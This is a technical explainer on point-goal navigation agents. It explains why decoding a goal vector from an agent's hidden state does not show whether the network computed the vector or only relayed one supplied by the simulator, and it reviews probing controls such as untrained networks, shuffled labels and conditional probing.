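# Supplied and internally computed goal vectors in point-goal navigation agents

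## Point-goal navigation and where the goal vector comes from

Point-goal navigation is a task in embodied AI, the field that trains agents to act in physical or simulated space. The agent starts at a random spot in a building, usually one it has never seen, and receives the coordinates of a destination as distances ahead and to the side. It has no map and must find its way with its own sensors. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave the task its usual name, PointGoal, and its main score in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. Most of the work happens in simulators built from 3D scans of real homes and offices. Researchers still use the task regularly. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes 984,000 point-goal training samples and treats the task as a controlled baseline because coordinates avoid the complications of language.

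To reach its destination, an agent needs a goal vector, which is the destination's displacement from the agent's current position. This vector changes whenever the agent moves or turns. In many published agents, the simulator calculates the vector and feeds it to the agent's neural network at each step, so it is a supplied vector. In other agents, the network has to derive a computed vector from other information, such as the goal's starting coordinates and the agent's own movement. Both kinds of agent may hold the vector in memory as the same two numbers, so finding those numbers does not show whether the vector was supplied or computed.

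### The task and its scores

Most papers follow the setup that Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) defined in *Habitat* for their simulator of the same name. The agent is an upright cylinder, 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall, with a colour camera, a depth camera, both or neither. Researchers call an agent with neither "blind". Every agent has four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, and stop. An episode succeeds only if the agent chooses to stop within 0.2 m of the goal, using at most 500 actions. *Habitat* measures this distance along the shortest walkable path, because a spot on the other side of a wall can be close to the goal in a straight line but far away on foot.

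Success rates from two papers are not always comparable, because turn angles and success distances vary. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) uses 30° turns, and *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) counts a stop within 0.36 m of the goal as a success.

Success alone would reward an agent that wanders through every room until it hits the right spot. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

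$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(a_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $a_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. If the goal is 4 m ahead and 3 m to the left in an empty room, the shortest path is 5 m. An agent that walks 4 m ahead, turns left and walks another 3 m covers 7 m and scores 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest path in half the episodes and fails in the rest.

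SPL counts only the distance travelled. As *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out, pausing or turning on the spot doesn't lower the score. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent learned where the goal was, so an agent can achieve a high SPL with either a supplied or a computed vector.

### The goal vector, step by step

Put the origin at the agent's starting point, with the first axis pointing the way the agent faces at the start and the second axis pointing to its left. Let $g$ be the goal in these coordinates, $p_t$ the agent's position after $t$ actions, and $\theta_t$ its heading, with left turns counted as positive. The goal vector is then

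$$v_t = R(-\theta_t)\,(g - p_t), \qquad R(\varphi) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}$$

The subtraction gives the displacement from agent to goal in coordinates fixed by the agent's starting position and heading. The rotation converts this into how far the goal is ahead of the agent and how far to its left. Many programs store the same vector in polar form, as a distance and a bearing.

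The goal is the same as in the SPL example, 4 m ahead and 3 m to the left. The agent takes four forward steps and then makes three left turns.

| Moment | Position | Heading | Goal vector (ahead, left) | Distance and bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0° | (4, 3) | 5 m, 36.9° left |
| After four forward steps | (1, 0) | 0° | (3, 3) | 4.24 m, 45° left |
| After three left turns | (1, 0) | 30° | (4.10, 1.10) | 4.24 m, 15° left |

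The turns change both components of the vector, even though neither the agent nor the goal has changed position. The goal now lies more directly in front of the agent, so the "ahead" component has grown.

The formula above needs the agent's position and heading. There is another way to arrive at $v_t$ that needs neither. Suppose that between two moments the agent moves by $d_t$, measured in its own frame before it turns, and then turns by $\Delta\theta$. Its new position is $p_t + R(\theta_t)\,d_t$ and its new heading is $\theta_t + \Delta\theta$. Put these into the formula, and the position and heading drop out:

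$$v_{t+1} = R(-\Delta\theta)\,(v_t - d_t)$$

The old vector and the latest movement are enough to compute the new vector. A forward step has $d_t = (0.25, 0)$ and no turn, so it subtracts 0.25 from the first component. A left turn has $d_t = (0, 0)$ and rotates the vector 10° to the right. If the agent in the table takes one more step forward, the rule gives (3.85, 1.10). The full formula gives the same result from position (1.22, 0.125) and heading 30°.

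An agent that works this way is doing path integration: it tracks where things are by adding up its own movements, or egomotion. The rule has no step that corrects mistakes. If the agent in the table miscounts a single 10° turn, its estimate of the goal's position shifts about 0.74 m to one side, more than three times the permitted stopping distance, and stays wrong by the same angle until some other information corrects it. In Habitat, an agent that chooses to move forward may hit a wall and stop short, or slide along it, so counting actions is unreliable. Savva and colleagues note that this makes tracking egomotion non-trivial even without motor noise.

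A perfect goal vector also leaves much of the task unsolved, because it points straight at the goal, even through walls. Savva and colleagues tested how well an agent does with the vector alone, using a simple "goal follower" that turns until it faces within 15° of the goal and then walks forward. It scored an SPL of 0.23 on Gibson and 0.12 on Matterport3D, two collections of scanned buildings.

### Three arrangements under one name

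In most of the papers, agents have a GPS+Compass, a simulated sensor that reports position and heading relative to the start of the episode, without error in the idealised task. The term "point-goal navigation" covers three setups that differ in what information reaches the neural network.

The simulator may evaluate the formula itself and supply the goal vector at every step. In *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2019), the agent always has the distance and direction to the goal. Habitat provides this vector through a standard sensor. AI Habitat's documentation for the *PointGoalWithGPSCompassSensorConfig class* says that the sensor outputs the goal's position in the robot's frame of reference, in polar form by default. AI Habitat's demonstration program, which a person steers from the keyboard, also prints the distance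 and angle to the goal on the screen. A supplied vector also makes it easy to decide when to stop. Anderson and colleagues had wanted a stop action as evidence that an agent understands it has arrived, but Mishkin and colleagues put a threshold on the supplied distance.

The network can instead receive the goal's starting coordinates, the agent's current position and its current heading as separate inputs. A set of blind agents from 2023 had inputs of this kind. If the simulator repeats the goal at every step, the network doesn't have to remember anything, but it must learn the subtraction and the rotation, which involves multiplying one input by the cosine or sine of another. These inputs also contain more information than the goal vector. Mishkin and colleagues observe that the agent's position and heading make three unknowns, while the goal vector has only two numbers. For example, an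 agent anywhere on a circle of radius 4.24 m around the goal would have the vector (4.10, 1.10) if it faced the right way.

The hardest version supplies the goal's coordinates only at the start. The network must then apply the update rule, or an equivalent, by estimating each movement from what it sees and its latest action. Habitat's public competition moved to this version after 2019. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the later challenge removed the GPS+Compass and added noise to the agent's movements and sensors.

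Savva and colleagues noted early on that nobody had fixed whether the agent receives the goal coordinates once, at the start, or afresh at every step, which they called a "conspicuous underspecification". They suggested that earlier authors had not worried about this because, without noise and collisions, every action produces a known movement, so the starting coordinates plus a record of the actions are functionally equivalent to a constantly updated goal. The two arrangements then provide the same information, but the simulator computes the current goal vector if the goal is updated at every step, while the network has to compute it if the coordinates are given only at the start.

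### Why the description of the task is a poor guide

Savva and colleagues addressed this by defining the task with a fixed goal and treating updates to the goal vector as a matter of sensors, which lets them compare agents by their sensors. An author can therefore correctly write that the goal is relative to the starting point and that the agent has a GPS+Compass, even though the network receives the already computed vector to the goal at every step. A reader who takes this description literally will think the network receives the fixed goal and the GPS+Compass readings as separate inputs.

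Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020), in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, define the goal relative to the starting location but describe a network that receives it relative to the current location. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*, also introduce a goal relative to the start, plus a position-and-heading sensor, but they build on an earlier network that takes the already computed goal vector as input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues place the goal "in a global reference frame" on one page and relative to the agent's position on another. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) uses the term "GPS information" for the distance or displacement to the goal, which a GPS receiver does not measure.

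Erik Wijmans renamed the sensors in a change to the Habitat repository. "PointGoalSensor" had been the name of the constantly updated vector. After the change, it meant the fixed starting coordinates, and the updated vector became "PointGoalWithGPSCompassSensor". Two experiments whose settings both list a PointGoalSensor may therefore have given their networks quite different inputs. Wijmans also noted that one can "fairly easily" compute the updated vector from the goal, GPS and compass readings. A programmer can do this with a line or two of trigonometry, but a network has to learn the computation.

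In 2018, Anderson and colleagues asked authors to state explicitly any assumption of perfect GPS or odometry, and most of these papers do. These statements show whether the agent has a position sensor, but not whether the network receives the sensor's readings raw or already combined with the goal. To find that out, one has to check the list of network inputs.

### DD-PPO, the agent that nearly solved the task

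Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained the best-known agent with a supplied vector in *DD-PPO*, which is named for its method of spreading a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, over many machines. They used 64 graphics processors to train the agent for 2.5 billion steps in under three days. Earlier work had stopped at 75 million steps.

At each step the network receives the previous action, the goal vector, and the camera image as condensed by a large image-processing network. Habitat supplies the goal as a distance and a bearing. Wijmans and colleagues replace the bearing with its cosine and sine, because the bearing jumps from 180° to −180° when the goal passes directly behind the agent, even though the goal's direction has barely changed. In the running example, the network would receive (5, 0.80, 0.60) at the start and (4.24, 0.97, 0.26) after the three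 left turns. A learned layer expands these three numbers to 32, which are combined with the condensed image and the previous action as input to a recurrent network.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps its memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step it combines the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ with the new input $x_t$ to produce the next one, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $f$ is learned in training. In DD-PPO the recurrent part is a two-layer LSTM, a common design, with 512 numbers per layer in most versions. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into probabilities for the four actions. Both what the agent remembers of earlier rooms and its current input have to pass through the hidden state.

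One version of the agent, which had a depth camera, reached the goal in 99.9% of validation episodes, all in buildings it had not seen in training, and had an SPL of 0.959. A larger version had the highest SPL, 0.969, and reached the goal in 99.7% of episodes. On the separate test set, the first version succeeded in 98.8% of episodes and the larger one in 98.0%. Both versions used the GPS+Compass, and the same method did far worse without it.

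Wijmans and colleagues also trained a blind version, which had the goal vector but no camera. It reached the goal in 97.3% of validation episodes, but its SPL was only 0.729, so it often took a long way round. It did well on short routes, which they say mostly require facing the target and walking straight. On routes of 20–25 m its SPL fell to about 0.3, against 0.95 for the agent with the depth camera. The simulator gave the blind agent the exact goal vector at every step, so it cannot have lost track of the goal on those long routes, but it could not see the walls.

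The agent always has the correct goal vector and makes excellent use of it, but its neural network doesn't compute the vector. Sensor code in the Habitat simulator does so before the network receives any input. The main text of the paper can give the impression that the agent works the vector out itself, since Wijmans and colleagues write there that it uses its GPS+Compass to compute the target's coordinates relative to its current state. "The agent" in that description includes the simulator's sensor code. In the appendix, they state more exactly that Habitat provides the vector.

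The distinction between supplied and computed goal vectors matters when researchers look inside the network. They usually do this with a probe, a separate model that they train to predict some quantity from the hidden state. They record the hidden state and the true goal vector at each moment as the agent moves, fit the probe on part of the recordings and test it on the rest. The probe has no effect on the agent. If it predicts well, the hidden state contains information about the goal vector in a form the probe can extract.

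Suppose a probe on an agent like DD-PPO returns the correct goal vector, (4.10, 1.10), after the three left turns. The network may only have passed along numbers it had just received. If the agent had instead received only (4, 3), once, at the start, the same result would mean that the network had tracked a metre of walking and 30° of turning. Decoding a goal vector from an agent's memory therefore doesn't alone show whether the network computed the vector or the simulator supplied it.

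## Why a supplied vector can be decoded from almost any network

A network that receives a goal vector at every step mixes it with other inputs and stores the mixture in its hidden state. A probe can usually recover the vector from this mixture, even if the network is untrained. This is a relay, meaning that the hidden state contains the goal vector but the network did not derive it.

### From the sensor to the hidden state

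DD-PPO processes the goal vector in the usual way. An embedding layer, which is a matrix of learned weights, expands the vector's three numbers to 32. Its output enters the LSTM with the previous action and the condensed camera image. Each LSTM unit adds a weighted sum of these inputs to a weighted sum of the previous hidden state, then passes the total through functions that keep it within a fixed range. None of these steps subtracts positions or rotates by a heading, because the simulator has already done both.

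In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) examined a point-goal agent with a similar layout. They could decode the target's distance and direction even from untrained versions, as long as the sensor was on, and a little linear algebra explains why.

### Why random weights do not hide two numbers

Leave out the image and the previous action for a moment, and write the goal vector as two numbers, ahead and left. Two linear layers in a row act as one, so a single matrix $W$ can stand for both the embedding and the recurrent layer's input weights. The update is

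$$h_t = f(W v_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $U$ holds the weights on the previous hidden state, $b$ is a list of constants and $f$ is the function that limits the range. $W$ has one row for each of the $n$ hidden units and two columns, one for each component of the goal vector.

Take $f$ away too, so that the update is purely linear. What matters now is whether $W$ has full column rank, which for two columns means that neither is a multiple of the other. If so, two different goal vectors can never produce the same $W v_t$, and a matrix $W^+ = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top$ exists that reverses the multiplication:

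$$W^+(h_t - b) = v_t + W^+ U h_{t-1}$$

Random weights meet the condition practically always, because two columns of random numbers would have to line up exactly to break it.

Two units are enough to recover the goal vector from the earlier example, (4.10, 1.10). Suppose the random weights make the first unit 0.5 × ahead − 0.2 × left, and the second 0.1 × ahead + 0.8 × left. The units have the values 1.83 and 1.29. Solving the two equations gives ahead = 1.90 × 1.83 + 0.48 × 1.29 = 4.10 and left = −0.24 × 1.83 + 1.19 × 1.29 = 1.10. A probe can do this without access to the weights, because linear regression finds the coefficients from the recordings.

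The leftover term, $W^+ U h_{t-1}$, is what the previous hidden state adds to the reading. The image and the previous action add terms of the same kind. Collect all of this other content in a list $q_t$ of $k$ numbers, entering through a matrix $N$:

$$h_t = W v_t + N q_t + b$$

A linear decoder $D$ exactly recovers the goal vector if $DW$ is the identity matrix and $DN$ is zero, so that it keeps the goal and cancels everything else. With random weights, such a decoder exists whenever $k$ is at most $n - 2$. It can separate the goal's two numbers from one unrelated number using three units, or from 510 unrelated numbers using 512 units.

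A real agent's image features and memory can easily exceed 510 numbers, so the cancellation won't be perfect. But those numbers don't vary independently, and regression only has to find a good compromise. The memory term also does less harm than one might expect, because it carries the previous goal vector. That vector differs from the current one by a single action, which in Habitat's usual setup is at most 0.25 m of walking or a 10° turn. Much of the interference is therefore a slightly outdated copy of the goal vector.

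A linear probe's score also depends on the coordinates it has to predict. In DD-PPO, a linear relay makes the distance to the goal and the cosine and sine of its direction available to a linear probe. To predict how far the goal is ahead and to the left, the probe would have to multiply the distance by the cosine and by the sine (for example, 4.24 × 0.97 and 4.24 × 0.26). A nonlinear probe can do this but a linear probe cannot, so the same relay may get a perfect score with the first set of coordinates and a mediocre one with the second.

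### What saturation and gates change

The function $f$, left out above, is often the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. If a weight of 0.04 multiplies a distance of 10 m, the total is 0.4 and tanh gives 0.38, so the relay is still almost linear. With a weight of 0.5, the total is 5 and the unit is saturated: moving the goal from 10 m to 11 m changes its output by less than 0.0001. Tanh is still reversible in exact arithmetic, but no practical probe will recover the one-metre difference from a change that small.

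A saturated unit still indicates which side of some line the goal is on. If $b$ is zero and the unit has no input besides the goal vector, the line passes through the agent's position. Many such units together determine the goal's bearing well but give no information about its distance. A nonzero $b$ or other inputs shift the lines away from the agent, which restores some information about distance. Saturation in a random network therefore makes the network's copy of the vector less precise, more so for distance than for direction.

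Gates are the multipliers with which LSTMs and similar networks control what enters memory. In the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate computed from the new input, $z_t$ is a list of gate values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. In an untrained network with small weights the gates stay near 0.5. The hidden state is then a blend of recent inputs, weighted one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on. When the agent walks straight ahead, that blend trails the true vector by about one step, or 0.25 m, which is hardly enough to spoil a decoder.

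Training could close the gates by driving $z_t$ to zero, and new goal vectors would then stop entering the hidden state. Random weights don't force this, and reward does little to encourage it, because the layer that chooses actions reads the hidden state and does better with a fresh goal vector there. An LSTM also keeps a separate internal memory behind an output gate, so a value can be present in the memory but faint in the output. A probe's result may therefore depend on which of the two the experimenter recorded.

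### Untrained networks as a control

The simplest check is to build the same network with random weights, run it on the same inputs and fit the same probe. If the probe scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the score is no evidence that training produced a computation.

In an early example from language research, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used linear probes to decode parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers. The probes reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM reading the same word vectors.

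More recent papers report similar results. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probes a network trained to build molecules piece by piece and compares it with an untrained copy on the same 32,054 molecules. The untrained copy scores within 0.036 of the trained network on every chemical property. On drug-likeness, the property of most interest, the untrained copy scores 0.581 and the trained network 0.586. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for interpretable features in three language models and their random counterparts, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. The trained models score between 0.76 and 0.84, and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' margin over chance to similarity between inputs that survives random projection, so this is also a case of a relay.

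*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the check into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. As a modern equivalent, the paper shows that a probe fitted to a fully randomised language model can classify sentiment as positive or negative with above-chance accuracy. It lists citing a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it as a distinct kind of error. Its remedy is to test results against a null hypothesis based on a fully randomised network, a network with one block re-randomised, or a partly trained checkpoint. For a navigation agent, a natural variant would be to keep the trained embedding and randomise only the recurrent layer, which would show how much of the probe's score comes from the input route alone.

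A gap between the trained and untrained scores is harder to interpret than a tie. Suppose a probe for the goal vector reaches 0.93 on the random network and 0.99 on the trained one. Training may have taught the network to compute something, or it may only have raised the weights on the goal input and lowered those on the image, giving a cleaner copy of the supplied vector. The second change would help an agent that steers by the goal vector, so we should expect a modest gap even from a network that only passes the vector along.

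A tie doesn't prove that training did nothing, either, because two networks can reach the same score by different means. Hewitt and Liang's second method was partly a way to distinguish such networks.

### Shuffled labels

A powerful probe may learn a task from scratch if its input preserves enough detail. Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

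The linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could memorise almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels.

The networks that had tied differed in selectivity, which was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained network relied more on word identity, while probes on ELMo had to use something the model had learned.

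*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise of control tasks, that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. It tests a probing method that had looked highly selective by other measures, and the method still reaches 74.48% on random tags. The paper suggests that the representation may itself supply what the control task needs.

Control tasks carry over to continuous targets like a goal vector. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) looks for the locations of places in language models by permuting the true values at random among the examples, fitting the probe to the scrambled data, and averaging over ten repetitions. It then reports

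$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

where PER stands for probe error reduction. If a goal-vector probe is off by 0.1 m on average and the scrambled version by 3 m, the PER is 0.97.

A relayed vector would easily pass the random-label control, because the real targets are in the hidden state and the scrambled ones aren't. The control shows that the probe reads its answer from the hidden state, but not how the answer got there, which is the question for a navigation agent. *To See or To Please* (2026) includes an example of a difference in the input passing this control. In three models that process images and text, a probe trained on random labels stays at chance in every layer, with averages between 0.478 and 0.486. On the same kind of hidden states, a probe for whether the model received the real picture or noise peaks at 0.99 or higher.

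*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This is also true of a network that only relays a supplied goal vector, because its hidden state encodes the vector in the sense that it contains the vector's values.

The shuffle can be designed to control for the most worrying shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The probes still beat this control, by 0.284 on average for one model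 and 0.263 for the other.

In a point-goal agent, a probe could succeed just by reading out the supplied vector. A control for this would shuffle the targets only among moments when the agent received the same vector. Those moments all have the same target, so the shuffle changes nothing and selectivity is zero whatever the network does.

### What the hidden state adds to the input

Conditional probing reaches the same result in a more general form. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes to predict a property $Y$. One receives only a baseline $B$, such as the input, with zeros in place of the hidden state. The other receives $B$ together with the hidden state $R$. The quantity of interest is the improvement:

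$$H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, R)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after using the best probe of a chosen type, such as linear probes or networks of a certain size. It is measured as that probe's average log loss. The true gain can't be negative, because the second probe can give the hidden state zero weight and match the baseline.

This differs from fitting one probe to the hidden state and another to the input, then subtracting their scores. Subtraction underrates a deep layer that has dropped what the input already contained and kept only new information. In RoBERTa, a language model, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that the part that fades is mainly what was already available in the input layer, and that the rest remains accessible much deeper.

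For an agent with a supplied vector, $Y$ in the formula is the current goal vector and $B$ is the same vector as the simulator delivers it. The first probe copies its input and makes no error, so the second can't do better. If we measure error as squared error, which is more convenient than log loss for a continuous quantity, the difference is $0 - 0 = 0$.

The probe's gain over the baseline is zero by construction, because the baseline is already perfect. It would be zero even if the network also computed the goal vector, for example by keeping its own estimate through path integration. The zero therefore isn't evidence against computation. While the input is present and exact, no probe for the current goal vector can show whether the network also computes it, however good the probe or large the dataset.

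If the goal sensor is noisy, a network could combine several readings with its own movements to get a better estimate of the goal vector than the latest reading provides. A probe would then do better on the hidden state than on that reading, though a fair baseline would include the earlier readings too. The baseline must also be in a form the probe can use. If the baseline gives distance and bearing, and a linear probe predicts how far "ahead" and "left" the goal is, the hidden state may show a gain merely because the network has changed the coordinates.

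The same situation occurs in several 2026 papers on language models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one target is whether a question falls before or after the end of the model's training data. One baseline for this target contains the label itself and scores 1.000, a figure the paper reports but calls tautological and excludes from the comparison. Simple features of the question's text reach about 95%, mostly through the year it mentions, and the hidden state adds 3 points. The paper treats that result as a check on the set-up, not as evidence about the model's internals.

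Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts a scale on the problem. Garg uses $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that a probe's predictions account for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The floor is the best $R^2$ attainable from a declared set of simple inputs, the ceiling is the best attainable from everything the model receives, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe's score then becomes

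$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For a supplied goal vector, the floor and the ceiling are both 1, so the headroom is zero and $U$ is undefined. Reporting $U$ as undefined is less misleading than reporting an $R^2$ of 1.

A probe can reveal more when the network has to work out the answer than when the input supplies it, as Garg's re-reading of a well-known experiment on Othello-GPT shows. Othello-GPT is a network trained on the moves of Othello, a game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. The list of moves shows who placed each disc, but the network has to work out who owns it after the flips. A floor that ignores flips gets 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for black, white and empty squares gets only 74%. With the board described as "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe gets 99% and recovers 92% of the headroom above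 the floor.

Comparing conditional gains across settings can mislead when the headroom above the baseline differs. When Garg moved a small network to harder data, its conditional gain on one target fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which looked like a worse internal representation. But the headroom had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the network's share of it stayed at 0.95. The same problem could arise when comparing two navigation agents with sensors of different quality. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) recommends reporting the scores of the baseline, the hidden state alone and the two together, along with the gain. For a probe on an agent with a supplied vector, these values would be roughly 1, 1, 1 and 0.

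### When the ingredients arrive separately

The situation changes if the network receives the goal's starting coordinates, its position and its heading as separate inputs. Take these as the baseline. The "ahead" component of the goal vector is

$$(g_x - p_x)\cos\theta + (g_y - p_y)\sin\theta$$

In the running example this is 3 × 0.87 + 3 × 0.5, or 4.10. A linear probe on the inputs can't reproduce this value because it can do the subtraction but not the multiplication. If headings and displacements in the recordings pointed evenly in all directions, independently of each other, the best linear prediction would be no better than always predicting the average. Real agents mostly face their goals, which makes linear prediction somewhat easier. Either way, the probe on the inputs leaves room for improvement, and a linear probe that also receives the hidden state may do better.

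That gain isn't yet a sign of learning, because random units can produce products too. Call the two factors $a$ and $c$. Then

$$ac = \frac{(a+c)^2 - (a-c)^2}{4}$$

Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Applying that function to a sum of $a$ and $c$ creates something like a squared term, and a linear probe can add and subtract such terms across hundreds of units to recover the product $ac$. The goal vector may therefore be much easier to decode from an untrained nonlinear network than from the raw inputs.

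Hewitt and colleagues deliberately allowed for this possibility in their definition. They give the example of a function that decrypts a message. Decryption adds no information in the strict sense, but it makes the message's topic far easier for a simple probe to predict, so they count this as usable information that the function has constructed. A random, untrained layer can also construct some usable information.

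Two changes would make the test stricter. The first is to run conditional probing on an untrained network as well and check whether the trained network's gain is larger. The second is to use a probe that can multiply. Such a probe can compute the goal vector from the inputs alone, so the gain shrinks back towards zero. The second change guards better against false positives, but it brings back the earlier problem that a network that had learned the rotation would also show no gain.

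### A perfect score and a score near zero

In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) report two results that show how little we can conclude from a decoding score, whether it is high or low. To build a robot navigator, they first trained an expert network to drive to objects in a simulated room using exact geometric information. They then trained a second network, the adapter, to imitate the expert's internal activations from a camera image and an instruction such as "Navigate to the chair". In the finished navigator, the adapter's output replaces the expert's own activations, and the expert's unchanged last layers turn it into wheel speeds.

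The expert's activations at this point are the "privileged latent", a list of 256 numbers. The expert receives 159 inputs. Nine describe the robot and its goal: the goal's position in the robot's own frame, the sine and cosine of the goal's bearing, the robot's velocity along two axes, its turning rate and the speeds of its two wheels. The other 150 describe 50 clusters of obstacles, each by two coordinates and a distance. The expert is therefore supplied with the goal vector and, separately, the goal's bearing. The network is feedforward, with a layer of 512 units followed by the 256 of the latent, so the latent doesn't also have to carry a memory of earlier steps.

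Subedi and colleagues fitted linear probes to 53,556 moments from 215 episodes and tested them on held-out episodes. For the privileged latent, $R^2$ was 1.000 for both coordinates of the goal and for its distance, and the average error in bearing was 0.03°. The results for the coordinates and bearing are what we would expect if the network only relayed its input, because those numbers entered it two layers earlier. Subedi and colleagues correctly claim only that the latent makes the geometry accessible.

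The distance to the goal isn't one of the nine inputs, and no weighted sum of them gives it exactly. The distance to the nearest obstacle, for which $R^2$ was 0.989, isn't supplied directly either, and computing it requires finding the smallest of the fifty distances the expert receives. The network has at least transformed its inputs in these cases. But the distance to the goal is a smooth function of two supplied numbers, and a wide layer of random nonlinear units would make it much easier to decode linearly. It is also close to the forward coordinate whenever the robot roughly faces the goal. An untrained expert would be the right comparison for both results.

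The same probes, applied to the adapter's output (the "predicted latent"), gave $R^2$ values near zero for the coordinates and distances. The adapter never receives a displacement, so it has none to pass on. The robot's performance suggests that the adapter still has some information about where the goal is. With the adapter in control, the robot reached its target in 90.4% of episodes in the training room, compared with 97.7% for the expert, and in 80.5% in an unseen room.

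Subedi and colleagues then passed both latents through the expert's last layers and compared the resulting commands, which steered in the same direction in 84.3% of held-out moments. This figure is hard to interpret without a chance level. If the expert steered left 80% of the time, an adapter that always steered left would agree with it 80% of the time. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 between the two sets of wheel commands are better evidence, because a constant command would produce no correlation. But they are moderate, corresponding to roughly a third of the variance.

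The low $R^2$ is compatible with useful steering because the probes were linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder must be to do so. The expert's last layers include another hidden layer of 128 units, so they can use structure that a linear probe misses. Steering also requires much less information than a full goal vector contains. To choose between left and right, a controller needs the side the goal is on but not the distance in metres. Subedi and colleagues conclude that the predicted latent keeps what the controller needs without explicitly reconstructing the geometry.

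It is unclear how common this is. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on small artificial tasks whose true state is known at every step, and compared their rewards with how well a probe could recover that state. Agents rarely earned high reward without a decodable state, and most agents whose state could not be decoded also performed poorly. Allchin also found the opposite mismatch, in which an agent's hidden state contained the task's state but the agent still controlled it badly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of how that can happen. A hidden state perfectly identifies which of two answers is correct, but the output layer always scores the first answer higher, so the network chooses it every time.

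## An experiment that decoded the goal with the sensor on and off

The most direct published evidence of a relay in point-goal navigation is probably from Dwivedi and colleagues. They tried to decode the goal from trained and untrained agents, with the goal sensor working and with noise in its place. Their method, iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts), uses probes to find out what the hidden state contains, then masks individual units (single numbers in the hidden state) to see whether the agent can still navigate.

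### The agents and the human driver

Dwivedi and colleagues studied two trained point-goal agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished household rooms. Both agents keep their memory in a GRU. One agent processes the camera image with a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, and the other uses a smaller network called SimpleConv. Each has an untrained counterpart with the same design and random weights.

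A sensor gives every agent the target's distance and orientation at each step, which together form a supplied vector in polar form. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, including two of the iSEE researchers, state that these readings are relative to the agent's current position in their own point-goal task.

The training software was *AllenAct* (2020), a framework for research on embodied agents. The point-goal agents in that paper trained for 75 million steps, about 3% as many as DD-PPO's best-known agents. They moved forward 0.25 m at a time and turned by 30°. Turns that large make a relay harder to decode. If the goal is 4.24 m away, a 30° turn shifts it by about 2.2 m in the agent's own frame, so a hidden state that blends the latest goal vector with the previous one matches neither well while the agent is turning.

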